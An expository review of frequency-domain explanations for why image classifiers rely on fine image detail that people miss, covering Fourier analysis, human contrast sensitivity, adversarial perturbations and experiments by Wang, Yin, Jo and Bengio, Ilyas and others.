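# Frequency-domain explanations of why neural networks react to image and sound detail that people miss

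## Spatial frequency and the argument that networks use detail people cannot see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on new photographs of the same kind, but they also make mistakes that people don't. A change to the pixels that a person can hardly see may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

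One family of explanations attributes the difference between people and networks to spatial frequency, a measure of how fine a pattern is. Human vision loses faint, fine detail, but a network receives every pixel as a number, however faint the pattern, and may come to depend on detail that the people who labelled the photographs never noticed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a formal argument in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Whether frequency causes the difference or only accompanies it is still an open question.

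### An image as a sum of waves

The simplest pattern in this field is the grating, a set of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles over a given distance, so thinner stripes have a higher frequency. An octave is a doubling of frequency. Fourier's theorem implies that any image is exactly the sum of some set of gratings.

The discrete Fourier transform finds that set. Take a greyscale image of N by N pixels, with brightness x[m,n] at row m and column n. For each pair of whole numbers k and l, the transform computes

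$$X[k,l]=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi i(km+ln)/N}$$

The exponential is a wave with k cycles down the image and l cycles across it. Multiplying each pixel by the wave's value there and adding up the products measures how strongly the image and the wave match. The result is a complex number whose size is the grating's amplitude, or strength, and whose angle is its phase, which sets where the light bars fall. With k and l counted from zero in both directions, the grating's frequency is √(k² + l²) cycles per image. The coefficient at k = l = 0 gives the average brightness. For a colour image, the same sum runs on each colour channel separately.

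The transform can also be reversed to turn gratings back into pixels. National Academies Press' *Basic Concepts in Fourier Analysis* explains that this conversion neither adds nor removes information, so the frequencies and the pixels describe the same picture.

A square-wave grating, whose bars have hard edges, is the sum of a sine wave of the same frequency, another at three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude, another at five times the frequency and a fifth of the amplitude, and so on. Each added wave makes the edges sharper. An edge therefore consists of waves at many frequencies, low as well as high, with phases that make them all pass from dark to light at the same place.

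A filter edits the transform before the return trip. A low-pass filter sets every coefficient above some cutoff frequency to zero, a high-pass filter does the same below the cutoff, and a band-pass filter keeps only what lies between two cutoffs. A low-passed photograph looks blurred. A high-passed one looks like thin, faint outlines on a flat ground, because the average brightness and the broad areas of light and shade have gone. The two halves add up to the original:

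$$x = x_l + x_h$$

Cutoffs from different papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues draw the boundary as a circle of radius r, so r = 12 keeps everything up to 12 cycles per image. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses a square and states its full width, so a low-pass square of width 12 reaches only about 6 cycles per image along the rows and columns.

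### Where photographs have their energy

Natural scenes generally have more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, analysed six outdoor photographs from England and Greece, all without buildings or roads, and found that amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is frequency. Energy is amplitude squared, so it falls roughly as 1/f². Six photographs is a tiny sample, but later work supports the pattern. Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001), in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, put the exponent for energy between −1.5 and −3, with a mean near −2. Field names a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

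It is therefore true that natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies, but the statement needs some care. The frequencies between f and 2f form a ring on the plane of k and l, and higher octaves have bigger rings with more coefficients in them. Adding up the energy in one octave, with c as a constant, gives

$$\int_{f}^{2f}\frac{c}{u^{2}}\,2\pi u\,du = 2\pi c\ln 2$$

The frequency f cancels out, so every octave holds the same energy. Low frequencies dominate because they hold that energy in very few coefficients. If a 224-pixel image followed the 1/f² law exactly, about 5 percent of its coefficients, those below 28 cycles per image, would hold about 70 percent of its energy, excluding average brightness. The frequencies above 56 cycles per image would make up about 80 percent of the coefficients but hold only a sixth of the energy, so a photograph's fine detail is spread across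 many weak coefficients.

The immediate reason for the fall is that neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness. The cause of that similarity is less clear. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, review three possible explanations: scenes look statistically alike at every scale, edges have a 1/f² spectrum of their own, or the sizes and distances of objects happen to produce the law. They also show that amplitudes alone reveal little about an image, since random noise with the falling amplitudes of a photograph contains no edges or contours because its phases don't line up.

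A disturbance counts as "high-frequency" relative to the spectrum of natural images. Yin and colleagues class random pixel noise as high-frequency, even though it has equal strength at all frequencies, because it has far more fine detail than a photograph does.

### What people can see at each frequency

Spatial frequency in a digital image is usually measured in cycles per image, but the relevant unit for the eye is cycles per degree of the visual field. Converting between them depends on the viewing distance. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…*, assume 60 pixels per degree, which is typical of a modern monitor, though they call the choice arbitrary. An image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for networks, then spans 224 / 60 ≈ 3.7 degrees, so a pattern of 28 cycles per image has 28 / 3.7 ≈ 7.5 cycles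 per degree. The finest pattern a row of pixels can represent alternates light and dark at every pixel, giving 112 cycles per image, or 30 cycles per degree. Anything finer appears as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. Doubling the viewing distance doubles all the figures in cycles per degree.

The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes how well an observer can detect gratings of different spatial frequencies. A grating's contrast is its maximum brightness minus its minimum, divided by twice the mean. Sensitivity at a given frequency is the inverse of the lowest contrast at which the observer can still detect the grating. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) measured sensitivity with themselves as the two observers. On a small screen area, it peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies.

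The CSF is therefore band-pass, so people see very broad and very fine patterns less well than those in between. Cai and colleagues put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, or about 7 to 15 cycles per image at their viewing distance. They link the loss at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system damp each other's responses, and the loss at high frequencies to the optics of the eye. The curve changes with viewing conditions. In dim light, Campbell and Robson's whole curve moved down and towards lower frequencies, and a larger grating raised sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 18 studies to build a model that also covers colour, flicker, and distance from the centre of gaze.

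People can still see detail at frequencies where their sensitivity is low, if the contrast is high enough. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 people and found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, for high-contrast black-and-white patterns. The 30 cycles per degree in the example above is well below that limit, but in a photograph the contrast at that frequency is usually too low for people to see the detail, because of the 1/f law.

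Contrast also affects how an edge looks. Campbell and Robson could tell square-wave gratings from sine-wave gratings only once the square wave's component at three times the base frequency had reached its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, they needed about 40 times the contrast at which they could first see the stripes.

The CSF describes only detection near threshold. As Cai and colleagues point out, gratings well above threshold appear about equally strong whatever their frequency. A filter shaped like the CSF therefore shows fairly well which parts of a scene people can't see, but is a poor guide to how the rest looks. Detecting a pattern also differs from using it to recognise an object, for which people rely on a band of frequencies known as the recognition channel.

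### Two kinds of damage

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular model give a wrong answer. The attacker searches among all images x′ within some distance ε of the original x for one that the model gets wrong. A common rule for ε is that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The model's adversarial robustness is its accuracy when every image is the worst one inside that limit:

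$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \min_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\ \alpha\big(f(x';\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here f(x′; θ) is the model's answer, y is the correct label, d measures distance, and α is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adversarial training, the most common defence, generates perturbed images during training and teaches the model their correct labels.

Common corruptions are kinds of image damage that are not designed to fool a model, such as noise, blur, fog or reduced contrast. Researchers measure their effect with benchmarks that apply each corruption at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies them to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. ImageNet-C applies them to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes.

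### The argument

The frequency explanation can now take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Images carry information about their labels at frequencies people barely perceive.
2. Trained networks use that information.
3. Their failures on perturbed images work through that use.
4. Removing the information, or filtering images as people do, would therefore remove the failures.

Wang and colleagues begin their formal argument by assuming that a person perceives only the low-frequency part of an image, x_l, while a network perceives both x_l and the high-frequency part, x_h. People supply the labels, so the labels depend on x_l alone. But training rewards any route to the right label, so if x_h happens to correlate with the label in the data, the network may use it. Wang (2020), a blog article also titled *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional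 neural networks*, claims only that networks have no incentive to ignore high frequencies, which does not require that they prefer them.

Each premise can be true even if the next one is false. Yin and colleagues trained networks on severely high-pass filtered ImageNet pictures, and the networks reached above 50 percent accuracy using detail that is nearly invisible to people. This strongly supports premise 1 but doesn't establish premise 2, because those networks had nothing else to learn from, and a network given the whole picture might not use the fine detail.

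Even if a network uses detail that people cannot see, its failures may have another cause. Fog and reduced contrast mostly disturb low frequencies, so errors on foggy pictures are unlikely to come from damaged fine detail. For adversarial perturbations, Wang and colleagues prove that a network cannot be both accurate and robust on an image x that it labels correctly but labels differently once x_h is removed, because the low-passed copy x_l is itself a perturbed image that the network gets wrong. The proof holds only if ε is larger than the distance between x and x_l. This condition is hard to meet, since removing all the fine detail tends to change the pixels beside a strong edge by much more than 8 steps in 255. Real attacks work within that smaller limit, and the proof does not show which frequencies they exploit there.

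Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, even for someone who accepts the rest. Wang reports that adversarially trained networks have smoother convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that a network slides across an image, and that smooth kernels pass very little high-frequency content. But smoothing the kernels of an ordinary network in several ways brought only marginal gains, and Wang concludes that high frequencies are one root of adversarial vulnerability among others. Filtering the input images stopped most attacks. Wang doesn't count this as a solution, because the filter masks the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. An attacker who searches differently may still find the weakness.

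### High-frequency, invisible and irrelevant

Discussions of this argument often conflate three claims about a pattern: that it is high-frequency, invisible, and irrelevant to the class. Only its frequency, in cycles per image, depends on the pattern alone. Visibility depends on contrast, viewing distance and the viewer, and relevance depends on the labels.

An image feature's spatial frequency, its visibility to people and its usefulness for classification can vary independently. The sharp outline of a bird's beak depends on high frequencies, and it is easy to see and helps identify the bird. A faint gradient across a medical scan, a fraction of a percent brighter on one side, has about the lowest frequency an image can hold and is invisible, yet it could indicate diseased tissue. A broad shadow across a photographed cat is low-frequency and obvious, but it doesn't help identify the animal.

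The mix-up matters most for small pictures. Wang and colleagues show CIFAR-10 examples split at r = 12, in which the network's answer follows a high-frequency part that people can barely make out. But a 32-pixel picture contains nothing above 16 cycles per image along its rows. If the picture is enlarged to the 3.7 degrees of the earlier example, 12 to 16 cycles per image become about 3.2 to 4.3 cycles per degree, which is around the peak of human sensitivity. If people miss this detail at that size, its low contrast is a more likely reason than its frequency, and a filter that copies the human CSF would let most of it through.

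"Irrelevant" is also ambiguous. Fine detail may have no part in what makes something a truck and still predict the label "truck" throughout a dataset. The argument only works if the detail is predictive, since training would otherwise give a network no reason to use it. But predictive shortcuts of this sort can exist at any frequency. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the label. Networks trained on those images did poorly once the pixel was removed. A single bright pixel has the same amplitude at every frequency, so the failure is not specific to fine detail.

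## Label information in frequencies people barely see

Premises 1 and 2 need different experiments. A researcher can check whether fine detail carries information about the label by training a network on high-passed pictures and testing it on new pictures filtered the same way. To check whether an ordinary network uses that information, the researcher has to train it on unfiltered pictures and filter only the test pictures.

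### Training on filtered pictures

The most striking evidence for premise 1 is still an experiment by Yin and colleagues. Their networks reached over 50 percent accuracy on ImageNet pictures that had been through a severe high-pass filter, while guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1 percent. The researchers had to rescale the pixel values to unit variance to make the filtered pictures visible to readers. Networks given only the lowest frequencies, which reduced each picture to a few blobs of colour, still reached over 30 percent.

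The leftover detail therefore contains information about the label. The rescaling also shows that people miss this information because the detail has very low contrast, since it becomes visible when the contrast is raised. Yin and colleagues did not ask people to name the objects in the rescaled pictures, so the experiment does not show how much of the human disadvantage would remain.

Most of the label information in fine detail is also in the coarse picture. In the same paper, a network trained and tested on images passed through a milder low-pass filter, a square 45 coefficients wide, scored 70.8 percent on ImageNet, against 76.2 percent for a network given unfiltered images. For a 224-pixel picture, that filter keeps about 4 percent of the coefficients and nothing above 22 cycles per image along the rows and columns. Fine detail alone is enough for 50 percent accuracy, but adding it to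 the coarse picture raises accuracy by only about 5 points.

Some of this label information may be unrelated to the object in the picture. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes networks that learned to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. Given only greyscale pictures with the frequencies below a radius of 40 removed, they were right 79.2 percent of the time. Accuracy was also high on low-passed pictures, so coarse detail also helps identify a collection. But if fine detail can identify a picture's source, a network may learn a link between detail and label in one dataset that fails in another.

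In a harsher test on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of each picture, then tested them on unfiltered pictures. Networks trained on the low part scored 62 percent with a cutoff of r = 4 and 77 percent with r = 16. Networks trained on the high part scored 94 to 99 percent on their training pictures, but on unfiltered pictures they scored 20 percent at r = 4 and about 10 percent, which is chance, at r = 8 and r = 12.

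This result doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' 50 percent, because the test pictures differ. Wang and colleagues tested on ordinary pictures, which contain strong, coarse waves that were absent from the high-passed training pictures. They had also rescaled the training pictures to the normal pixel range, so the fine detail was much fainter in the test pictures. The result shows that a rule learned from fine detail alone fails when the coarse picture is restored, but it is weak evidence about how much label information the detail holds.

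### Testing ordinary networks on filtered pictures

Two years before Wang and colleagues, Jo and Bengio asked how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) could do so well on new photographs yet fail on adversarial perturbations. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), they proposed that training and test photographs share many superficial cues, so a network can score highly without learning anything like the concept of a truck.

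To test this, they wanted to change a picture's statistics without changing what a person would call it. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One was low-passed, with a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN. For the other they drew a random mask once, which deleted each coefficient with a probability of 10 percent, and applied that same mask to every picture. They judged from sample pictures that the objects remained easy to recognise, but did not run a test with people. They then trained networks on each version and tested them on all of them. The error rates of their 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

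| Training pictures | Tested on unfiltered | Tested on low-passed | Tested on randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Low-passed | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

The ordinary network lost 18 points when frequencies above 11 cycles per image were removed, and the network trained on randomly filtered pictures lost 28. On SVHN, the corresponding gaps were 6 and 8 points. Depth made little difference, as a 92-layer network had gaps of 20 and 28 points on CIFAR-10.

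The size of the drop evidently depends on how unfamiliar the test pictures are as well as on what they lack, so the 18 points are hard to read as the share of accuracy that the ordinary network draws from fine detail. A hard cutoff also adds faint ripples around edges, which the network had never seen. The network in the random-filtering row trained on pictures with a tenth of their coefficients missing at all frequencies, so it had slightly less fine detail to learn from, yet low-passing hurt it much more than it hurt the ordinary network.

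In the second row, the network trained without frequencies above 11 cycles per image made only about one more error per hundred ordinary pictures than the network trained on all frequencies. Ordinary training produces a network that makes more errors when fine detail is removed, even though a network trained without that detail can do almost as well.

Training on all three versions together narrowed the gap to 2 points. Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network any concepts, and compare it to adversarial training, which protects against the attacks used in training but not against attacks in general. They may be right, but their filters can't settle it, because a network that did recognise trucks by their shape might also fail on rippled pictures if it had never seen any. The table does show that networks closely fit the frequency statistics of their training set.

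A cleaner test of premise 2 is to give an ordinary network only the fine detail. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, did this with CIFAR-10 and found a steep fall:

| Frequencies kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|
| Above r = 10 | 43.2% |
| Above r = 12 | 27.2% |
| Above r = 14 | 14.3% |
| Above r = 16 | 10.5% |
| Above r = 18 | 8.3% |

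Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, so an ordinary network gets some label information from detail above 12 cycles per image but practically none from detail above 16, which in a 32-pixel picture consists only of diagonal patterns. These filtered pictures are as unfamiliar to the network as Jo and Bengio's, so the figures may understate how much it uses the same detail in a complete picture.

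Lin and colleagues also compared the class information in the filtered pictures with what remained late in the network. They measured local edge directions in the pictures with a standard hand-designed method, and the classes differed noticeably at every frequency, including the highest. In the network's second-to-last layer, which feeds the final decision, the classes had moved further apart for low and middle frequencies but had almost merged for the highest. This is the most direct evidence that premise 1 can hold in a frequency band where premise 2 fails.

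Wang and colleagues found a similar ordering in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. On the usual measure of precision, an ordinary detector scored 35.6 percent on unfiltered pictures, 27.5 percent on low-passed ones and 10.7 percent on high-passed ones. They point out that people would also miss some small objects in the blurred pictures, so the drop on low-passed pictures may not reflect a difference between people and networks. In 1,684 of the pictures, however, the detector did better on some objects after the fine detail was removed, and the researchers could not see why.

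### When a network takes up fine detail

How much fine detail a network uses depends on whether that detail predicts the label. Lin and colleagues showed this by altering CIFAR-10. They trained small filters that gave each picture an extra peak of energy at high frequencies, then restored the original low frequencies. In one version of the dataset, all pictures went through the same filters. In the other, each class had its own filters, so the added detail identified the label.

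They trained a network on each version and tested it on only the high frequencies, above r = 12, of matching test pictures. The network trained with class-specific detail reached 68 percent accuracy, compared with 27 percent for ordinary training. The network trained on pictures with extra high-frequency energy but no added class information reached only 16 percent. Networks therefore used fine detail much more when it helped predict the label, but not when it was merely stronger. This fits the mechanism Wang and colleagues propose, in which training rewards the use of any information that leads to the right label.

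The training method also affects how much a network uses high frequencies. Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy on the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of pictures while they varied the training recipe. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, raised accuracy on both parts. They argue that rescaling makes the high-frequency part, which is usually faint, easier to pick up. In support, they found that batch normalisation helped less when they trained on low-passed pictures. Mix-up, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels, left overall accuracy about the same but made the network respond much more to high frequencies, so two networks with similar accuracy can rely on quite different detail.

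### From striking examples to a formal claim

The best-known evidence for premise 2 is a set of eight CIFAR-10 images, including a frog, a truck and a cat, that Wang and colleagues split into low- and high-frequency parts at r = 12. An ordinary network misclassified the low-frequency part of each image, although to a person that part looks almost identical to the original.

The examples are real but unusual. In the blog article, Wang reports about 600 such pictures. If all 600 come from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the effect appears in about 6 percent of them. As a check, Wang and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which does not sort by frequency, to separate each picture into strong and weak components, and they found far fewer cases. So the network was probably not just responding to weak components of any kind.

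Wang and colleagues' proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict requires only one picture that the network labels differently once its high-frequency part, x_h, is removed, so it doesn't show how common the conflict is. The proof also doesn't depend on frequency. The same reasoning holds if the low-frequency part, x_l, is replaced with any altered copy that people would label as before, such as a slightly rotated one. The theorem is therefore about inconsistent answers in general, and only the examples connect it to fine detail.

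In the kernel-smoothing test that brought only marginal gains, Wang and colleagues replaced each weight in a trained network's first layer with

$$w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in N(i,j)}w_{h,k}$$

where N(i,j) is the set of eight neighbouring weights and ρ sets the amount of smoothing. They then attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in many small steps, each chosen to raise the network's error. With a limit of about 8 brightness steps in 255, the results were:

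| Network | Clean pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.8% | 33.7% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures by 22 points and left its accuracy under attack below chance. Smoothing helped more when the attacker could make larger changes. When the limit on those changes was tripled, it raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 3.8 to 13.1 percent.

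If attacks worked mainly through the first layer's response to fine detail, smoothing should have blocked far more of them. But the test is rough, because a three-by-three kernel is too small to cut off high frequencies cleanly and the later layers had been trained with the original kernels. The result counts against the simplest form of premise 4, though a better filter might still block more attacks.

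### Features that generalise

Another line of evidence starts from adversarial perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

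$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\geq\rho>0$$

(The ρ here has nothing to do with smoothing.) It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat, then labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the photographs in the resulting dataset look mislabelled. The researchers then trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

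Networks trained on perturbed pictures, each labelled with a new class chosen at random, reached 63.3 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 87.9 percent on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. In a stricter experiment, every dog was labelled a cat, every cat was given the same third class, and so on. The visible content of the training pictures then consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would do badly in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the reduced ImageNet. The networks can only have learned this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

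A weakness of the random version is that a perturbation may also slightly strengthen robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) traced at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 percent accuracy to this effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the stricter version ties robust features to the wrong label, so any leakage would lower accuracy.

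This experiment gives stronger evidence than filtering does that networks use the non-robust features available to them. The perturbations change the predictions of a normally trained network, and new networks learn the same features even when robust ones are also available. Engstrom and colleagues caution that not every model will necessarily learn a useful feature in the data.

Several writers have linked these features to fine detail. Yin and colleagues think the invisible high-frequency features they describe are probably related to them, and Wang proposes that they are high-frequency signals. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, suggests that we may fail to recognise them because we can't grasp "high-frequency features" spread across the image.

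But the definitions and the relabelling procedure concern only a feature's correlation with the label and the size of the change needed to reverse that correlation, not the feature's frequency. When Engstrom and colleagues discussed networks that learn from high-pass filtered images, they welcomed the result as a complement to their own and left characterising such features to future work. One could connect these features to frequency by restricting the perturbations to a single frequency band before relabelling, then testing which bands a network can still learn from.

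There is a good reason to expect some overlap. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the case of a linear feature, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of that sum across pictures, an attacker who can move a picture by a distance of up to ε reduces the feature's usefulness to

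$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sigma}$$

A feature is therefore fragile if it varies little from picture to picture. For a single grating of frequency f, the typical amplitude in photographs falls roughly as 1/f, so the attacker's term grows in proportion to f, and a grating at 12 cycles per image loses six times as much as one at 2. But the formula depends on variation, not frequency itself, so a slight, broad colour cast that hardly varied between pictures would be just as fragile.

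Goh plotted a set of linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, and the high-frequency ones were less robust and less useful than the others. No single feature was clearly both useful and non-robust, and Goh had to add many weak ones together to make one that was. This was a linear model with only two classes, but it suggests that if fine detail misleads networks, it does so through many faint patterns that are each of little use alone.

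### Classes recognised from a few frequencies

Averages over all classes can hide a network's strong reliance on particular frequencies for a few of them. Shunxin Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for such cases in ten ImageNet classes. They deleted one frequency at a time from all the pictures of a class and recorded how much an ordinary network's error grew. They then filtered every test picture to keep only the 5 percent of frequencies that mattered most for that class, and ran the network again.

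Recognition fell sharply for most classes, but the network still identified 80 percent of the zebras. It also labeled 12 percent of the other pictures as zebras, up from 0.2 percent. It identified 54 percent of the container ships and labeled 19 percent of the other pictures as container ships. Shunxin Wang and colleagues call this a frequency shortcut, meaning a small set of frequencies that is enough to produce the label, whatever the picture shows. Because they trained the network on complete pictures, the result is evidence that it uses these frequencies, at least for these classes.

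These frequency shortcuts are weaker evidence that networks use detail people barely see. Zebra pictures have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, presumably because of the stripes, which anyone can see. The network labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" with high confidence. Other shortcuts relied on shape. For example, a network trained on pictures with their textures replaced recognised 98 percent of Siamese cats from 5 percent of the frequencies, but it also mistook more than half of all the other pictures for Siamese cats. The useful frequencies can be low or high, depending on what distinguishes a class.

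The researchers argue that shortcuts stop networks from learning more meaningful features, and cite a test in which the zebra network recognised only 3 percent of horses in paintings, cartoons and other artwork. But the network had no label for horses and the test counted "zebra" as the right answer, so the low score is not much of a failing.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search to all thousand ImageNet classes. They divided the spectrum into large blocks, tried many random selections of 60 percent of the blocks, kept the selections with the lowest error for a class, and repeated this with smaller blocks. Six rounds leave about 5 percent of the frequencies. Deleting frequencies one at a time would have taken about 8,500 hours and missed frequencies that matter only in combination. Both convolutional networks and transformers,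 a newer design, had shortcuts for some classes, but for many others the selected frequencies gave almost no correct answers. The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures. They helped on new test sets that preserved texture and hurt on sketches and cartoons.

Shunxin Wang and colleagues also ran the search five times on the same CIFAR-10 network. For aeroplanes, the runs selected different frequencies, but the filtered pictures showed similar stripes at different angles. The network seems to respond to a line-like feature of aeroplanes that many sets of frequencies can produce.

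## How frequency sensitivity is measured, and where the measurements mislead

Filtering the test images, as Jo and Bengio did, estimates frequency reliance, which is how much a network's accuracy depends on the image information at a given frequency. Many of the field's best-known results instead measure frequency sensitivity or perturbation spectra. Frequency sensitivity is how much a network's output or accuracy changes when a researcher adds a signal at a given frequency. A perturbation spectrum shows how much of an adversarial perturbation's energy lies at each frequency.

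Premise 2 is about what a network relies on. Premise 3 also needs evidence that attacks work through the detail the network relies on. A hypothetical example shows that a network can be very sensitive to fine patterns even if both premises are false.

### Three measures of one invented classifier

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by the strength of three waves in the picture: a coarse one (L), a middle one (M) and a fine one (H). L is 6 in every cat photograph and −6 in every dog photograph, while M and H are always 0. The classifier computes a score

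$$s = L + g(M) + 2H$$

and answers "cat" if s is above 0 and "dog" if it is below. At exactly 0 it guesses. The function g is 0 as long as M stays between −3 and 3. Outside that range it changes by 10 per unit, so g(4) = 10 and g(−4) = −10.

A sensitivity test adds a wave of strength 4 with a random sign. A coarse wave shifts the score by 4, which never changes the answer. A middle wave shifts it by 10 and a fine wave by 8, and either one changes the answer whenever the sign is unfavourable. A reliance test deletes one wave at a time. The perturbation spectrum describes the smallest change that flips the answer, which has a length of about 2.7 and combines the coarse and fine waves. It doesn't include the middle wave, because that wave has no effect below a strength of 3.

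| Wave | Error after adding it at strength 4 | Accuracy lost after deleting it | Share of the attack's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0% | 50 points | 20% |
| Middle | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| Fine | 50% | 0 points | 80% |

The classifier is sensitive to middle and fine waves even though they contain no information about cats or dogs. M and H are 0 in every training picture, so the training data provide no signal for correcting how the classifier responds to those waves.

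### Adding waves to a picture

A Fourier heat map shows a model's error when a single wave of fixed strength is added, with one cell for each frequency and direction. Yin and colleagues compute the altered picture as

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

To fill in cell (i, j) of the map, researchers change each test picture X to X + rvU. U is a wave with the cell's frequency and direction, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The number v is the norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The sign r is +1 or −1 at random, and flipping it swaps the wave's light and dark bars. In a colour picture, each channel gets its own wave. The researchers colour each cell by the network's error over many altered pictures, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map. To map a layer inside the network, they replace the error with the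 average distance between the layer's outputs for the clean and altered pictures.

A heat map therefore estimates sensitivity to one wave at a time, at one strength. The strength is often greater than it sounds. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4. One channel of a 32-by-32 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the root-mean-square change is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{1024}}=0.125$$

on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 of the 255 brightness steps. The wave's peaks reach 0.18, which on a mid-grey background gives a contrast of about 35 percent. Anyone can see that. Heat maps made at this strength mostly test visible patterns, so they can't show that a network reacts to detail people miss.

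The same norm is also a smaller change per pixel in a larger picture. The norm of 15.7 that Yin and colleagues used for ImageNet is much larger than 4, but over 224 by 224 pixels it is a root-mean-square change of only 0.07. At a norm of 40, a root-mean-square change of 0.18, the error was at least 95 percent over a large area around the centre of the map, so the map can't show differences between those frequencies. A good control is to repeat the map at several strengths, report the contrast at which the error passes a fixed level for each frequency, and compare that contrast with the human threshold.

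The rule used to separate "low" from "high" frequencies on a heat map can also mislead. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which uses heat maps to compare networks that have lost most of their connections, counts a cell as low-frequency if |i| + |j| is at most 8. This makes a pattern with 8 cycles down and none across low-frequency and a pattern with 5 cycles in each direction high-frequency, even though the second has a lower frequency, √50 ≈ 7.1 cycles per image. Measuring the straight-line distance from the centre avoids this error.

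Real damage contains many waves at once, so band-limited noise approximates it more closely than a single wave does. Researchers filter random pixel noise to one band, rescale it to a fixed norm and add it to the picture to estimate sensitivity to the band as a whole. Critical band masking uses such noise to find the frequencies an observer needs for recognition, and Cai and colleagues put it on a plain background to test contrast sensitivity. But even noise with the right spectrum may not represent real damage well. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the spectrum of fog, the network became more robust to coarse waves but less accurate on foggy pictures.

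Researchers must also decide how much noise each band gets. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used bands one octave wide and gave each the same total power. Each octave has about four times as many Fourier coefficients as the one below it, so a coefficient in one band gets about four times the power of a coefficient in the next band up. Their bands are centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, a span of six octaves, so a coefficient in the lowest band gets roughly 4,000 times the power of one in the highest.

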